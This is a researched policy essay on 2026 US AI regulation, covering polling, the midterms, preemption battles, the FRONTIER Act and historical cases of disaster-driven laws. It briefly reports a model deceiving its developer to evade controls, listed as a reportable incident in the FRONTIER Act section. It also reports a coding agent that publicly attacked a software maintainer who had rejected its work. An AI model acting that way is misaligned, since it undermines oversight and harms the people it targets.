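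Groups that want stricter rules have an interest in how their poll questions are worded. Americans for Responsible Innovation also asked its Republican sample how the government should approach risky AI systems. Half chose a safety review like the one for new medicines, 41% chose compulsory government approval before release, and 9% chose "neither", the only other option. Yet 29% of the same people had just said they preferred voluntary testing or none at all, so about a fifth of the sample gave a stricter answer when there was no mild option. AIPI mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks in a question about government testing.

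Most of these questions also left out the possible downsides of regulation. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) is more useful because respondents to its April survey had to choose between stricter rules and keeping the lead over China. A majority still chose stricter rules. Republicans were more opposed than Democrats or independents, but more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. This is awkward for Trump's team, which had based its 2025 policy on the need to keep the lead over China.

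People can want AI rules and still doubt that the government could write good ones. The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February, and 67% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, according to The Next Web (2026). Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans. Some Democrats may have been judging the administration that would do the regulating.

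These results don't show that AI decides votes. Navigator Research (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in closely fought congressional districts which issue Congress should make its top priority, and 1% named AI. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staff, 93% expected the cost of living to be among voters' top three issues in November, and 6% expected AI or data centres to be.

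A politician cannot safely ignore a 1% issue, though. R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that legislators also worry about opinions that voters do not yet hold strongly, because an opponent or a disaster may stir them up. An opponent would have plenty of material for stirring up opinions about AI.

### AI in the November elections

Data centres had become an election issue by November. They were a major factor for more than half of voters, according to exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Large majorities, nationally and in every closely contested Senate state, opposed having one built in their community. The rise from 1% in May is smaller than it looks, because Navigator had asked for a single top priority and the exit polls did not. CBS News found that data centres were still not the most crucial issue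 and attributed the Republican defeat mainly to the economy.

Much of the anger at data centres was about money. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes how voters linked them to higher electricity bills, and how candidates combined the two in one argument about affordability. Voters also worried about AI taking jobs. But people who oppose a data centre because it will raise their electricity bills do not necessarily support testing frontier models.

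Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thought that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost, and Public First, the network that wants stronger safeguards, called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", as Stan reported. Public First has an obvious interest in that reading. Republicans lost control of both chambers that night, and many of these candidates would probably have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. Alex Bores, a legislator who lost his New York primary in June after a multimillion-dollar fight between the networks, said more modestly that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

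Republican leaders had already chosen a response to complaints about utility bills. In September the House was preparing to vote on a Ratepayer Protection Act, which aims to stop communities from paying more because of data centres, and the White House was just as eager to reassure voters. A president can respond to this concern without testing AI models.

### The split among Trump's supporters

Trump faced a more direct challenge from his own side. On 15 May 2026 a conservative group called Humans First sent him a letter with more than 60 signatures, asking for mandatory testing and government approval of dangerous frontier models before release. The signatories included Steve Bannon, about three dozen church leaders and Amy Kremer, a longtime Tea Party activist who chairs the group, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*.

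The letter's signatories argued that if an AI model can help someone design a biological weapon or break into a power grid, the government should treat it as seriously as nuclear systems and aviation. Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release* also reports their view that no company should decide alone to deploy such a model. The letter used the language of Trump's movement, objecting to "unelected elites" who experiment on the public, as quoted in Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026).

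The party's technology wing opposed even a voluntary version. According to Politico, which Kahn cites, Sacks told Trump that voluntary vetting would turn into licensing in practice and slow down new models, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls. Trump cancelled the signing of the voluntary order three days after Axios published the letter.

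Sacks's warning about licensing was reasonable, because labs had little freedom to refuse a request after the June export controls on Anthropic. His warning about a later administration is less persuasive, because a future president who wanted compulsory testing would face the same legal limits with or without a voluntary programme. The letter also had a weakness, in that it asked for an executive order requiring approval, which a president probably cannot impose on companies without a statute.

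The two sides also disagree about which mistake would do more harm. Bannon's allies fear the release of a dangerous AI model that can't be recalled, while Sacks fears that many small delays will add up and let China take the lead.

It is hard to say how many voters supported the letter. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists signatories from the Future of Life Institute and the Alliance for Secure AI, which are professional AI campaign groups. Polls suggest that many Republicans agreed with the signatories, but exit polls suggest that this did Trump little harm. Most Republican voters opposed a data centre in their area but still voted Republican. Bannon can use his podcast to embarrass the president, but he cannot easily threaten to make those voters switch to the Democrats. Axios found that even officials who supported testing had backed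 away from government approval, and the order Trump signed in June was voluntary.

### Why state laws force a bargain

Unlike voters and podcasters, states can bind companies without the president's consent. In September 2025, California passed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Labs sell the same model across the country, so they will often follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere, which leaves California to set the rules if the federal government does nothing.

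Companies ask for preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, and Republicans had 53 seats in 2025 and 2026. They needed votes from Democrats, who wanted a federal rule in return. Some Republicans also wanted one, because they did not want to tell their own governors that states could not protect children from chatbots.

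In 2025 Republicans tried to preempt state AI laws without offering concessions in return. The House put a ten-year moratorium on such laws into Trump's tax and spending bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Seventeen Republican governors objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

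The vote left the states free to legislate, but fewer senators opposed preemption than voted against the moratorium. Once Blackburn's deal had collapsed, the moratorium was going to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Senators had rejected only preemption with no federal standard behind it. In December, Republican leaders failed again to pass preemption, this time as part of the annual defence bill.

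**Executive Order 14365.** Trump then tried to put pressure on the states himself. His order of 11 December 2025, as the Federal Register (2025) printed it, called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and gave several agencies work to do in the meantime:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose some of their remaining money from a federal broadband programme, as far as the law allowed.
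- Other agencies had to consider whether they could give grants only to states that had no such laws or promised not to enforce them.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones. Its deadline ran from the publication of Commerce's list.

The disclosure standard was the only item that might have given the public a new federal rule in place of the state laws. The order also told Trump's advisers to draft a proposal for Congress that would leave alone state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and the state's own use of AI. These exceptions applied only to the proposal, so the order did not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

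A president cannot repeal a state law, and Trump's order left them all in force. The task force can win only if a judge agrees that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. Its argument about interstate commerce looks hard to win because the Supreme Court upheld a California pork law in 2023 that mostly affected farmers in other states. Losing grant money is a more immediate threat, but a state can choose to give up the grant and keep its AI law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a safety law similar to California's, about a week after the order, and Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315.

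The White House sent Congress a proposed AI framework on 20 March 2026, asking lawmakers to override state laws that burdened AI and to stop states from regulating how companies develop it. In return, the framework offered protections for children, creators and electricity customers. It advised against creating a new federal body to write AI rules and included no compulsory safety tests for frontier models. Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, published her own draft that month. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* says her draft would have overridden at least some state laws while leaving states some power to protect consumers.

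The framework did not become law, but it committed Trump to asking Congress for a statute, which gave Democrats a chance to set conditions for their support.

### The price in Congress

The first detailed offer came in June from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws on model development for three years but left states free to regulate how people use models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, it would have turned the main parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law. Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) said it would also authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, which was getting $15 million.

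A few members of each party supported the Great American AI Act. The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against it within hours (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier safety anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it displaced so much state law.

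The sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). This one would bind companies. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), a new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, license the outside organisations that check them and receive reports of serious incidents. Reportable incidents include the theft of a model's weights and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

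Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill would override state laws immediately and permanently, while the system of outside checks would take years to build. It also objected that developers would keep the final decision on whether to release a dangerous model. The timing objection is strong, but Congress could meet it by keeping each state law in force until its federal replacement is ready. The disagreement over who decides on release is much harder to settle, because the White House and most of the industry have resisted giving the government that power.

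By September the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was publicly more open to regulating AI than the president. On the day of Trump's "hoax" post, Thune told reporters who asked about frontier models that "Guardrails there make sense to me", though he wanted a light touch and mentioned the race with China. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reports that he was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a bill to make frontier developers guard against catastrophic risks and submit to federal oversight. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries wanted to slow AI development. Speaker Mike Johnson acknowledged that "we may need to do something", but House leaders gave no sign that they would keep the chamber in session to act.

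Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) connected the lack of agreement with Trump's opposition. A Republican senator who votes for a frontier-safety bill risks angering the president's supporters, and gains nothing if Trump vetoes it. Two weeks later the Senate talks had stopped. Cruz said that without a bipartisan agreement his committee could not take up a bill before the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress in January (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

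Meanwhile, state lawmakers had stopped waiting for the federal government to act. In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state frontier-safety laws asked the labs themselves to work together to prevent a catastrophe.

By early December 2026, the bargain had produced no binding federal rule, and the states had kept their laws. The election gives Democrats control from January over which bills reach the floor, so Republicans and the industry can no longer hope for preemption on the terms they offered in March. But Democrats will still need Republican votes to pass a safety law through the Senate, and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to enact it.

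## How an outside event becomes a policy change

For most of 2026, large majorities of Americans wanted stricter rules on AI, and Congress passed none. Federal policy on most subjects barely changes from one year to the next, until an accident or an alarming discovery helps to pass a bill that had been stalled for a decade. Most accidents don't change policy, and since the 1980s political scientists have tried to explain why some do, often by studying oil spills, earthquakes and nuclear accidents.

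### Streams, shocks and long periods of calm

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) grew out of an unflattering theory of organisations. In 1972 Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen had argued that problems, solutions and decision makers move through an organisation separately and often meet by chance. Their account included "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer", as Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) quotes it. Kingdon saw something similar in Washington and described three streams:

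- **Problems:** the conditions that compete for officials' attention.
- **Policies:** the proposals that experts, agencies and lobbyists have developed.
- **Politics:** party control, interest groups and the national mood.

A policy window opens when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. A policy entrepreneur, Kingdon's term for someone who puts time and money into a proposal, has to connect the three before officials turn to something else. Officials seldom stay interested long enough for anyone to design a policy from scratch, so the solution often has to exist before the problem becomes urgent. When Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in the spring of 2026, the Commerce Department already had testing agreements they could expand.

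Kingdon's theory is easy to apply but hard to disprove, because anyone who already knows that a law passed can conclude that a policy window must have been open. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the theory, but only 334 that set out to apply it. It also quotes an earlier review, which found that researchers defined the same terms differently.

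Thomas Birkland made one part of the theory easier to measure by narrowing the term "focusing event", which Kingdon had used for anything from a disaster to a policymaker's personal experience. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event. Such an event is sudden and relatively rare, it does harm or reveals possible harm to a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of it "virtually simultaneously". Birkland called these events "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention one will attract. His definition covers a demonstration of what a new AI model can do, even if nobody gets hurt, but not a gradual rise in AI-assisted fraud, which officials would notice through statistics.

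Frank Baumgartner, whose study of lobbying found that most policies had not changed after four years, studied the long periods of calm in policy with Bryan Jones. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) set out their theory, punctuated equilibrium, in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*. The theory starts from the limits of attention: specialists can work on thousands of issues at once, out of public view, but Congress and the president can deal with only a few. A single interest sometimes dominates the specialists on an issue, helped by a favourable public image. Nuclear power had such an image when people associated it with progress and expertise.

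Such a group can withstand pressure for years. Once critics had led people to associate nuclear power with danger and pollution, however, outsiders with powers of their own took an interest in it, and the old group began to lose control. Each newcomer can attract others, so policy may change greatly in a short time. The newcomers often create institutions that preserve the change after the public has lost interest.

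Federal budgets fit this pattern. *Discrediting the Status Quo* (Baumgartner 2012) plots annual changes in about sixty categories of spending from 1947 to 2008. Most fell between a 5% cut and a 15% increase, but there were surprisingly many enormous jumps. The figures don't show what caused each jump, so they are better evidence for the pattern than for the explanation of it.

Trump's AI policy followed a similar course on a smaller scale once the fear of attacks on banks had brought in the Treasury.

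### Which disasters led to laws

*After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska, and public outrage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had less concrete results. Birkland attributes this difference to the fact that people could see the oil but not the effects of the meltdown, and to the already highly polarised politics of nuclear power. Neither the meltdown nor the tanker's grounding killed anyone, so deaths do not explain the difference.

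The spill was only one cause of the law. The House and Senate had been working on rival versions since 1975, so much of the text existed before the spill. Kurtz also warns in *Coastal Oil Pollution* (2004) against crediting the spill alone, because a crisis combines with other short-term and long-term pressures.

The economist Matthew Kahn, in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts* (2007), studied both accidents and three others:

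| Disaster | What followed in the United States | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Love Canal, 1978: toxic waste under a New York neighbourhood | The Superfund law of 1980 | About $30 billion by 2000, on 1,500 sites |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | More inspectors, operator training and emergency planning | Limited, because there were few plants |
| Bhopal, 1984: a gas leak in India that killed more than 2,000 people | A public register of factories' toxic emissions | A division with $6.6 million of the environment agency's $8.4 billion budget in 2004 |
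| Chernobyl, 1986: a Soviet reactor accident | Almost no change in nuclear regulation | Minimal |
| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 | Spillers liable for clean-up and damages |

Superfund grew so large because there were many waste sites, often abandoned, that the government had to find and clean up itself. In the other cases, it could pressure existing companies. Frontier AI is closer to nuclear power, with only a few companies to supervise, so even a strong reaction to an AI accident would not necessarily create a large agency.

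Kahn also tested whether disasters change legislators' minds by comparing how the same House members voted on fifteen bills connected with the five disasters and on other environmental bills in the same years. On average, members were about five percentage points less likely to take the environmentalists' side on the disaster bills, apparently because committed environmentalists sponsored more of these bills and made them stricter. Once Kahn allowed for the sponsor's record, the difference almost disappeared.

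Members' votes on nuclear liability also suggest that disasters convert few people. The House voted in 1975 and again in 1987 on making the industry liable for more of the damage from an accident. Of the 129 members who voted both times, 25 switched to opposing the idea and only five to supporting it, even though Three Mile Island and Chernobyl happened between the two votes. Kahn may understate the effect of disasters, because his list of important votes mostly leaves out nearly unanimous ones. The House passed its final bill on oil-spill liability, for example, by 375 to 5.

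An event can also draw attention without leading to a law. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues give the example of school shootings, a subject so divisive that each side uses the event to promote its own account of the problem. They add that a single event seldom opens a window for policy change, and that it more often takes repeated experience of the same problem.

Even a new law does not prove that officials have learned anything. In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland found that federal policy on natural disasters favours relief over prevention, because politicians gain more from helping victims. Between 1988 and mid-1996, the government's main programme for reducing future damage received less than 2% of the amount spent on general disaster relief. The emergency agency FEMA started a more ambitious prevention programme, Project Impact, in 1997, and the Bush administration ended it in 2001. Birkland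 thinks it was easy to end partly because FEMA's director had created it without a mandate from Congress. Voluntary AI testing under an executive order also lacks such a mandate, which makes it easier to end.

### Four effects of a shock

An event can move a president by giving officials new information, by threatening them with blame, by bringing forward a proposal that was already waiting, or by changing who is in the coalition for and against action. These effects often occur together, but they leave different evidence:

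| Effect | What changes | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| New information | Officials' estimate of the danger | Their private assessments change, even if the public never hears of the event |
| Threat of blame | The political price of having done nothing | Action follows news coverage more closely than actual damage, and weakens when coverage falls |
| Waiting proposal | Which measures are ready | The measure closely matches a draft written before the event |
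| New coalition | Who takes part, and on which side | New departments or companies join, or opponents switch sides, and they defend the policy after attention fades |

An accident may change policy because it gives officials new information or because it exposes them to public blame. Either explanation could account for why American regulators changed little after Chernobyl. Voters rarely blame a president for a foreign accident, and the regulators thought American reactors were too different for this one to reveal much about them. A secret near miss at home would be a better test, since it would inform officials without exposing them to public blame, but historians usually have to wait decades for the records.

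Kahn's results suggest that in Congress the last two effects matter more than changed minds. A disaster gives committed sponsors a chance to bring their bills to a vote. A president is a single decision maker, so one person's change of mind matters far more than it does in Congress.

The June 2026 order on frontier models seems to have had several causes. The 2025 action plan already contained a proposal, and the Treasury had joined the coalition. Scott Bessent's fear for the banks suggests that the administration was responding to new information, though it may also have acted because it would have been blamed for a banking crisis.

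### An illustrative model of the decision

A small model can show why a shock often leads to a voluntary step instead of a binding rule. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a president acts if

**p × L × r > C**

where *p* is the chance of a disaster as the president sees it, *L* is the political loss a disaster would cause, *r* is the share of that loss a measure would prevent, and *C* is the measure's political cost. The left side is the loss the president expects to avoid by acting. *L* is 100 throughout.

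| Situation | p | r | C | p × L × r | Worth taking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict measure, before a shock | 0.01 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | No |
| Strict measure, after a shock | 0.05 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Strict measure, after lobbying | 0.05 | 0.3 | 2 | 1.5 | No |
| Lighter measure, after the same shock | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Yes |

Lobbyists can make a strict measure less attractive to the president without persuading the president that AI is safe. They might warn that the measure would reduce investment or give China a lead. A binding rule could also be struck down in court, whereas companies may even help announce a voluntary arrangement.

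Without the lobbying, the president would have chosen the strict measure, for a net gain of 0.5 compared with 0.1 for the lighter one. The lobbying weakened the policy but did not prevent it. At the higher cost, *p* would have to rise above 0.08, perhaps through a second shock, before the president preferred the strict measure. If *p* instead fell below 0.04 as memories faded, even the lighter measure would no longer be worth its cost.

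Congress responded similarly after Three Mile Island. Public support for building more nuclear plants fell from 57% the month before the accident to 46% a month after it. On 29 November 1979, the House rejected a six-month halt to new construction permits by 254 votes to 135. The same day, it voted 217 to 161 to require the regulator to report which reactors met particular safety rules. It also approved another $5 million to train on-site inspectors, by 350 to 10.

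The model assumes that the president is already thinking about the problem, whereas Baumgartner and Jones would say that getting the president's attention is most of the difficulty. It also treats *L* as fixed, when *L* should rise along with *p* after a shock, because a president who does nothing will probably take more of the blame for the next disaster. But the downsides of a measure come now, while the disaster may come under a later president.

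Nobody knows *r* for a new technology, and a measure can protect a president from blame without making anyone safer. Under the model, a measure with an *r* of zero isn't worth adopting, but a president who needs to be seen doing something might adopt it anyway. In *Policy Shock*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues found that responses to crises ranged from "cosmetically masking inaction" to tighter standards.

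The first policy response to an event can affect whether a stronger one follows. A voluntary testing programme trains staff and establishes habits that could make a compulsory one easier to introduce later, as David Sacks feared when he opposed the May 2026 order. It could also convince people that the government has already dealt with the problem.

### The dispute over warning shots

People who work on AI safety call an event a "warning shot" if it does limited harm but alerts people to a much greater danger. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that some writers use the term more broadly, for any event that increases concern about an existential risk. People in the field disagree over whether small AI incidents will lead to good rules, hasty rules or indifference.

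*Preparing for a warning shot* makes the hopeful case that an incident can help safety advocates win support for regulation. They have struggled to do so for dangers nobody has seen, because governments are bad at acting on abstract predictions. After an incident, advocates can ask officials to respond to a failure that has already happened, and many more people will understand the request.

Elmore is more doubtful in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, arguing that an event works as a warning only if people already know that it would confirm the danger, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. A reply to the essay objects that the idea of a warning shot is circular because, by definition, nothing terrible has happened yet, so what one person calls a warning shot another can call a minor bug that engineers can easily patch.

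*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers define reportable incidents before they release a frontier model and promptly notify a government agency when one occurs. The agency would contain the incident, investigate the AI system and strengthen defences against future incidents. The response could begin before people agreed on what the incident meant, though officials would still have to argue about any new law.

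Setting the threshold is difficult. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tests a set of criteria on ten cases, sorting them into cases to escalate, cases that deserve an alert and cases to discard. A network of more than 280 websites that planted Russian propaganda in AI training data qualified for escalation. A coding agent that researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work got only an alert. This makes sense if the test is harm already done, but the second case may matter more as a warning, because the agent chose a hostile act that nobody had asked for.

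Reporting by companies would not catch everything either. Intelligence analysts, journalists and outside auditors uncovered the propaganda network, which data from the AI systems did not reveal. Companies may also say little after an incident becomes public. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examines 638 media reports on 48 incidents that drew a public response from an organisation allegedly responsible. It finds that the response depended heavily on who had built the system and who had been harmed.

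Others worry more about rushed rules. *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, an article on that law, describes a familiar pattern in which an environmental crisis prompts a response from Congress that is "sometimes an overreaction". The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic, which the Commerce Department lifted within three weeks, may be a similar overreaction in AI. Officials can reduce the risk of haste by drafting and testing rules before they need them. Rushed rules are particularly worrying if they create permanent institutions, which can preserve bad policy as well as good.

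The opposite danger is that people get used to incidents. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) used incident data from 2018 to 2024 to make three forecasts, the middle of which reaches about 1,000 AI incidents a month worldwide by 2030. Few of those could be rare enough to meet Birkland's definition. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* adds that societies may be less able to notice warnings than they once were, partly because the information people receive has become less reliable.

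However, frequent incidents do not always make people indifferent. Baumgartner and Jones think that minor events can add up to a sudden change, and repeated floods or fires have taught some governments more than a single one did. The outcome probably depends on whether people see a series of incidents as one problem or as many separate bugs. A record of incidents helps, as do experts who keep explaining the risk. Birkland found that 210 of the 345 *New York Times* stories about earthquakes between 1990 and 2002 appeared when no particular earthquake was in the news, compared with 13 of 376 for hurricanes. AI may be more like earthquakes in this respect, because many researchers write about its future dangers.

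*Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* uses pandemics to argue that even a very large warning may achieve little. COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet the American government continued to fund some research that makes viruses more dangerous. In May 2025, five years after the pandemic began, Trump ordered agencies to end or suspend funding for the riskiest of this research. By then, many of his supporters had come to believe that the pandemic began in a laboratory.

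## Presidents who accepted regulation after a disaster or scandal

After a disaster or scandal, John F. Kennedy, George W. Bush (twice) and Donald Trump accepted regulation that went further than they had earlier wanted or been willing to fight for. In two of these four cases, though, senators had written much of the law before most Americans had heard of the event.

### Kennedy and the 1962 drug law

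In April 1961 Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee who had been investigating drug prices, introduced a bill to regulate the industry. At the time, the law required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. Kefauver wanted proof of both. He also wanted to lower prices by making companies license their patented drugs to competitors after three years.

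Wilbur Cohen, who handled health legislation for the Kennedy administration, recalled in the National Library of Medicine's *Wilbur J. Cohen* (1974) that education and Medicare came first and that the patent dispute was "problem number 37". In September 1961 the health secretary, Abraham Ribicoff, told Kefauver's subcommittee that he supported its aims but not its bill. Kennedy's staff also distrusted Kefauver because they suspected he was still running for president.

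Kennedy largely supported Kefauver's bill but did not push hard for it. In March 1962 he asked Congress for stronger drug laws. In April, his *Letter to Senator Eastland on Pending Legislation Relating to Drug Marketing* (1962) urged James Eastland, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, to pass the bill that year. Kennedy accepted that the licensing provision would have to wait, but asked for several additions, including a power to withdraw a drug if there was substantial doubt about its safety or effectiveness.

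But the bill did not have the votes. Kennedy told Cohen to work out a compromise with Kefauver on patents. Cohen replied that he would do it only on a direct order, because a deal with Kefauver would not win over any of the bill's opponents. Kennedy did not give the order. Instead, Cohen negotiated in a room next to Eastland's office with Lloyd Cutler, who represented the drug companies, and a lawyer for the committee's Republicans. They produced about a dozen amendments, which Cohen's interviewer, the historian Richard McFadyen, thought had "sort of gutted the bill". Kefauver learned of them in June and denounced the "secret meeting" on the Senate floor. Ribicoff then told a House committee that the administration did not support them.

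Thalidomide, a sedative first sold in Germany, caused severe birth defects in 8,000 to 10,000 babies around the world. It was never sold in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept asking its American distributor for better evidence of safety. Doctors in Germany and Australia identified the drug as the cause in late 1961. The following spring Helen Taussig, an American heart specialist who had seen the injured babies in Europe, warned the FDA and then Congress. A few newspapers reported her warnings, but the coverage did not last.

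Kefauver's staff revived the bill. They told the Washington Post about Kelsey, according to the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, an interview with the agency's historian, and the paper put her on its front page in July. Americans soon learned that more than 1,000 doctors had received thalidomide for testing and had given it to thousands of patients, including several hundred pregnant women. The FDA and some members of Congress had known about the birth defects for months, so publicity explains the timing of the bill's revival better than new information does.

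At a news conference on 1 August 1962, Kennedy cited thalidomide and complained that the drug bill the Senate Judiciary Committee had approved in July "does not go far enough" (*The President's News Conference*, 1962). Two days later he sent the committee's chairman, Senator Eastland, amendments to strengthen the bill (*Letter to the Chairman, Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 1962). The Senate passed the bill 78 to 0 on 23 August. The House approved the final version 347 to 0 on 4 October (Voteview, *87th Congress > House > Vote 226*), and Kennedy signed it on 10 October.

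Under the new law, a company had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and could no longer start selling it just because the FDA had failed to object within 60 days. The FDA also gained more control over drug trials and factories. Time's *Medicine*, published that month, attributed the law to the shock over thalidomide and gave little credit to Kefauver's three years of investigation. That fairly explains why Congress acted, but the investigation did much to determine what Congress passed. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so the law's main new requirement, proof of effectiveness, would not have kept it off the market. Cohen similarly said that after the disaster Congress could have passed a bill that merely opposed thalidomide.

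Kefauver never got his licensing provision, which had nothing to do with drug safety. The law has lasted, and companies still have to prove that a new drug works before they can sell it.

### Bush and the airport screeners

Before September 2001, airlines hired private companies to screen passengers and bags, and these companies paid their staff poorly. The Federal Aviation Administration had spent five years on a rule to certify the companies but had not finished it when hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September.

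Later that month, Bush proposed that the federal government set the standards and supervise the screeners, while private companies continued to employ them. Senators of both parties, led by the Democrat Ernest Hollings and the Republican John McCain, wanted the screeners to be federal employees. The Senate passed their bill 100 to 0 on 11 October (Voteview's *107th Congress > Senate > Vote 295*). The Los Angeles Times' *Aviation Security Bill Clears U.S. Senate* reported that the administration and some House Republican leaders objected to hiring more than 18,000 federal workers, and that a White House spokesman had "serious concerns" about the transition.

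Federal rules at the time allowed passengers to carry knives with blades under four inches, so better screeners would not necessarily have stopped the hijackers. But the screening companies were easy to blame, because the largest, Argenbright, had pleaded guilty the year before in a case about untrained screeners and false records.

On 1 November the House rejected the Senate's version by 218 votes to 214 and passed its own. The Congressional Research Service's *Selected Aviation Security Legislation in the Aftermath of the September 11 Attack* explains that the House bill put security under a new agency in the Transportation Department and let contractors do the screening under federal supervision. Bush backed the House bill but indicated that he would sign whatever Congress sent him, which weakened the House Republicans' position in the negotiations.

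The final law combined the new agency from the House bill, the Transportation Security Administration, with the federal screeners from the Senate bill. It passed the House by 410 to 9 on 16 November (Voteview's *107th Congress > House > Vote 444*). Bush signed it three days later and thanked Congress for working with him "despite divergent views" (*Remarks on Signing the Aviation and Transportation Security Act*, 2001).

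Bush's side won one concession, which allowed airports to ask to return to private screeners after three years, according to PBS NewsHour's *Congress Sends Aviation Security Bill to President* (2001). When the three years were up, nearly all airports kept federal screeners. San Francisco was the largest exception, and its private screeners worked under federal supervision.

### Bush and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

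The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding its debts from investors. In March 2002 Bush published a ten-point plan that relied largely on the existing powers of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator. He wanted chief executives to vouch personally for their companies' accounts and an independent board to oversee accountants. The House passed a fairly mild bill in April. Paul Sarbanes, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, wanted a stronger board and strict limits on the consulting work auditors could sell to the companies they audited.

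On 25 June the telephone company WorldCom disclosed that it had disguised $3.8 billion of ordinary expenses as investments. Sarbanes's committee had already backed the new accounting board by 19 June, as a Wall Street Journal headline cited in the SEC Historical Society's *Wrestling with Reform* shows. *Corporate Excesses Fuel Regulation*, an article on the law, is therefore wrong to include WorldCom among the scandals that broke before Sarbanes could find enough votes in the committee. Earlier scandals at companies such as Tyco and Adelphia may well have helped him there.

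WorldCom mattered more in the full Senate and at the White House. Bush went to Wall Street on 9 July and called for longer prison sentences for fraud, but share prices kept falling. Reporters were also asking about his late disclosure of share sales when he was a company director. By 12 July the New York Times was reporting that Republicans in Congress were going further than he had. The Senate passed Sarbanes's bill by 97 to 0 on 15 July. The Congressional Record's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2002) shows senators taking up the final version on 25 July. It passed the House by 423 to 3 and the Senate by 99 to 0 that day.

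George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July 2002 and compared it to Franklin Roosevelt's reforms. The act created a board to inspect auditors, made executives criminally liable for knowingly certifying false accounts, and required companies to assess their own financial controls every year.

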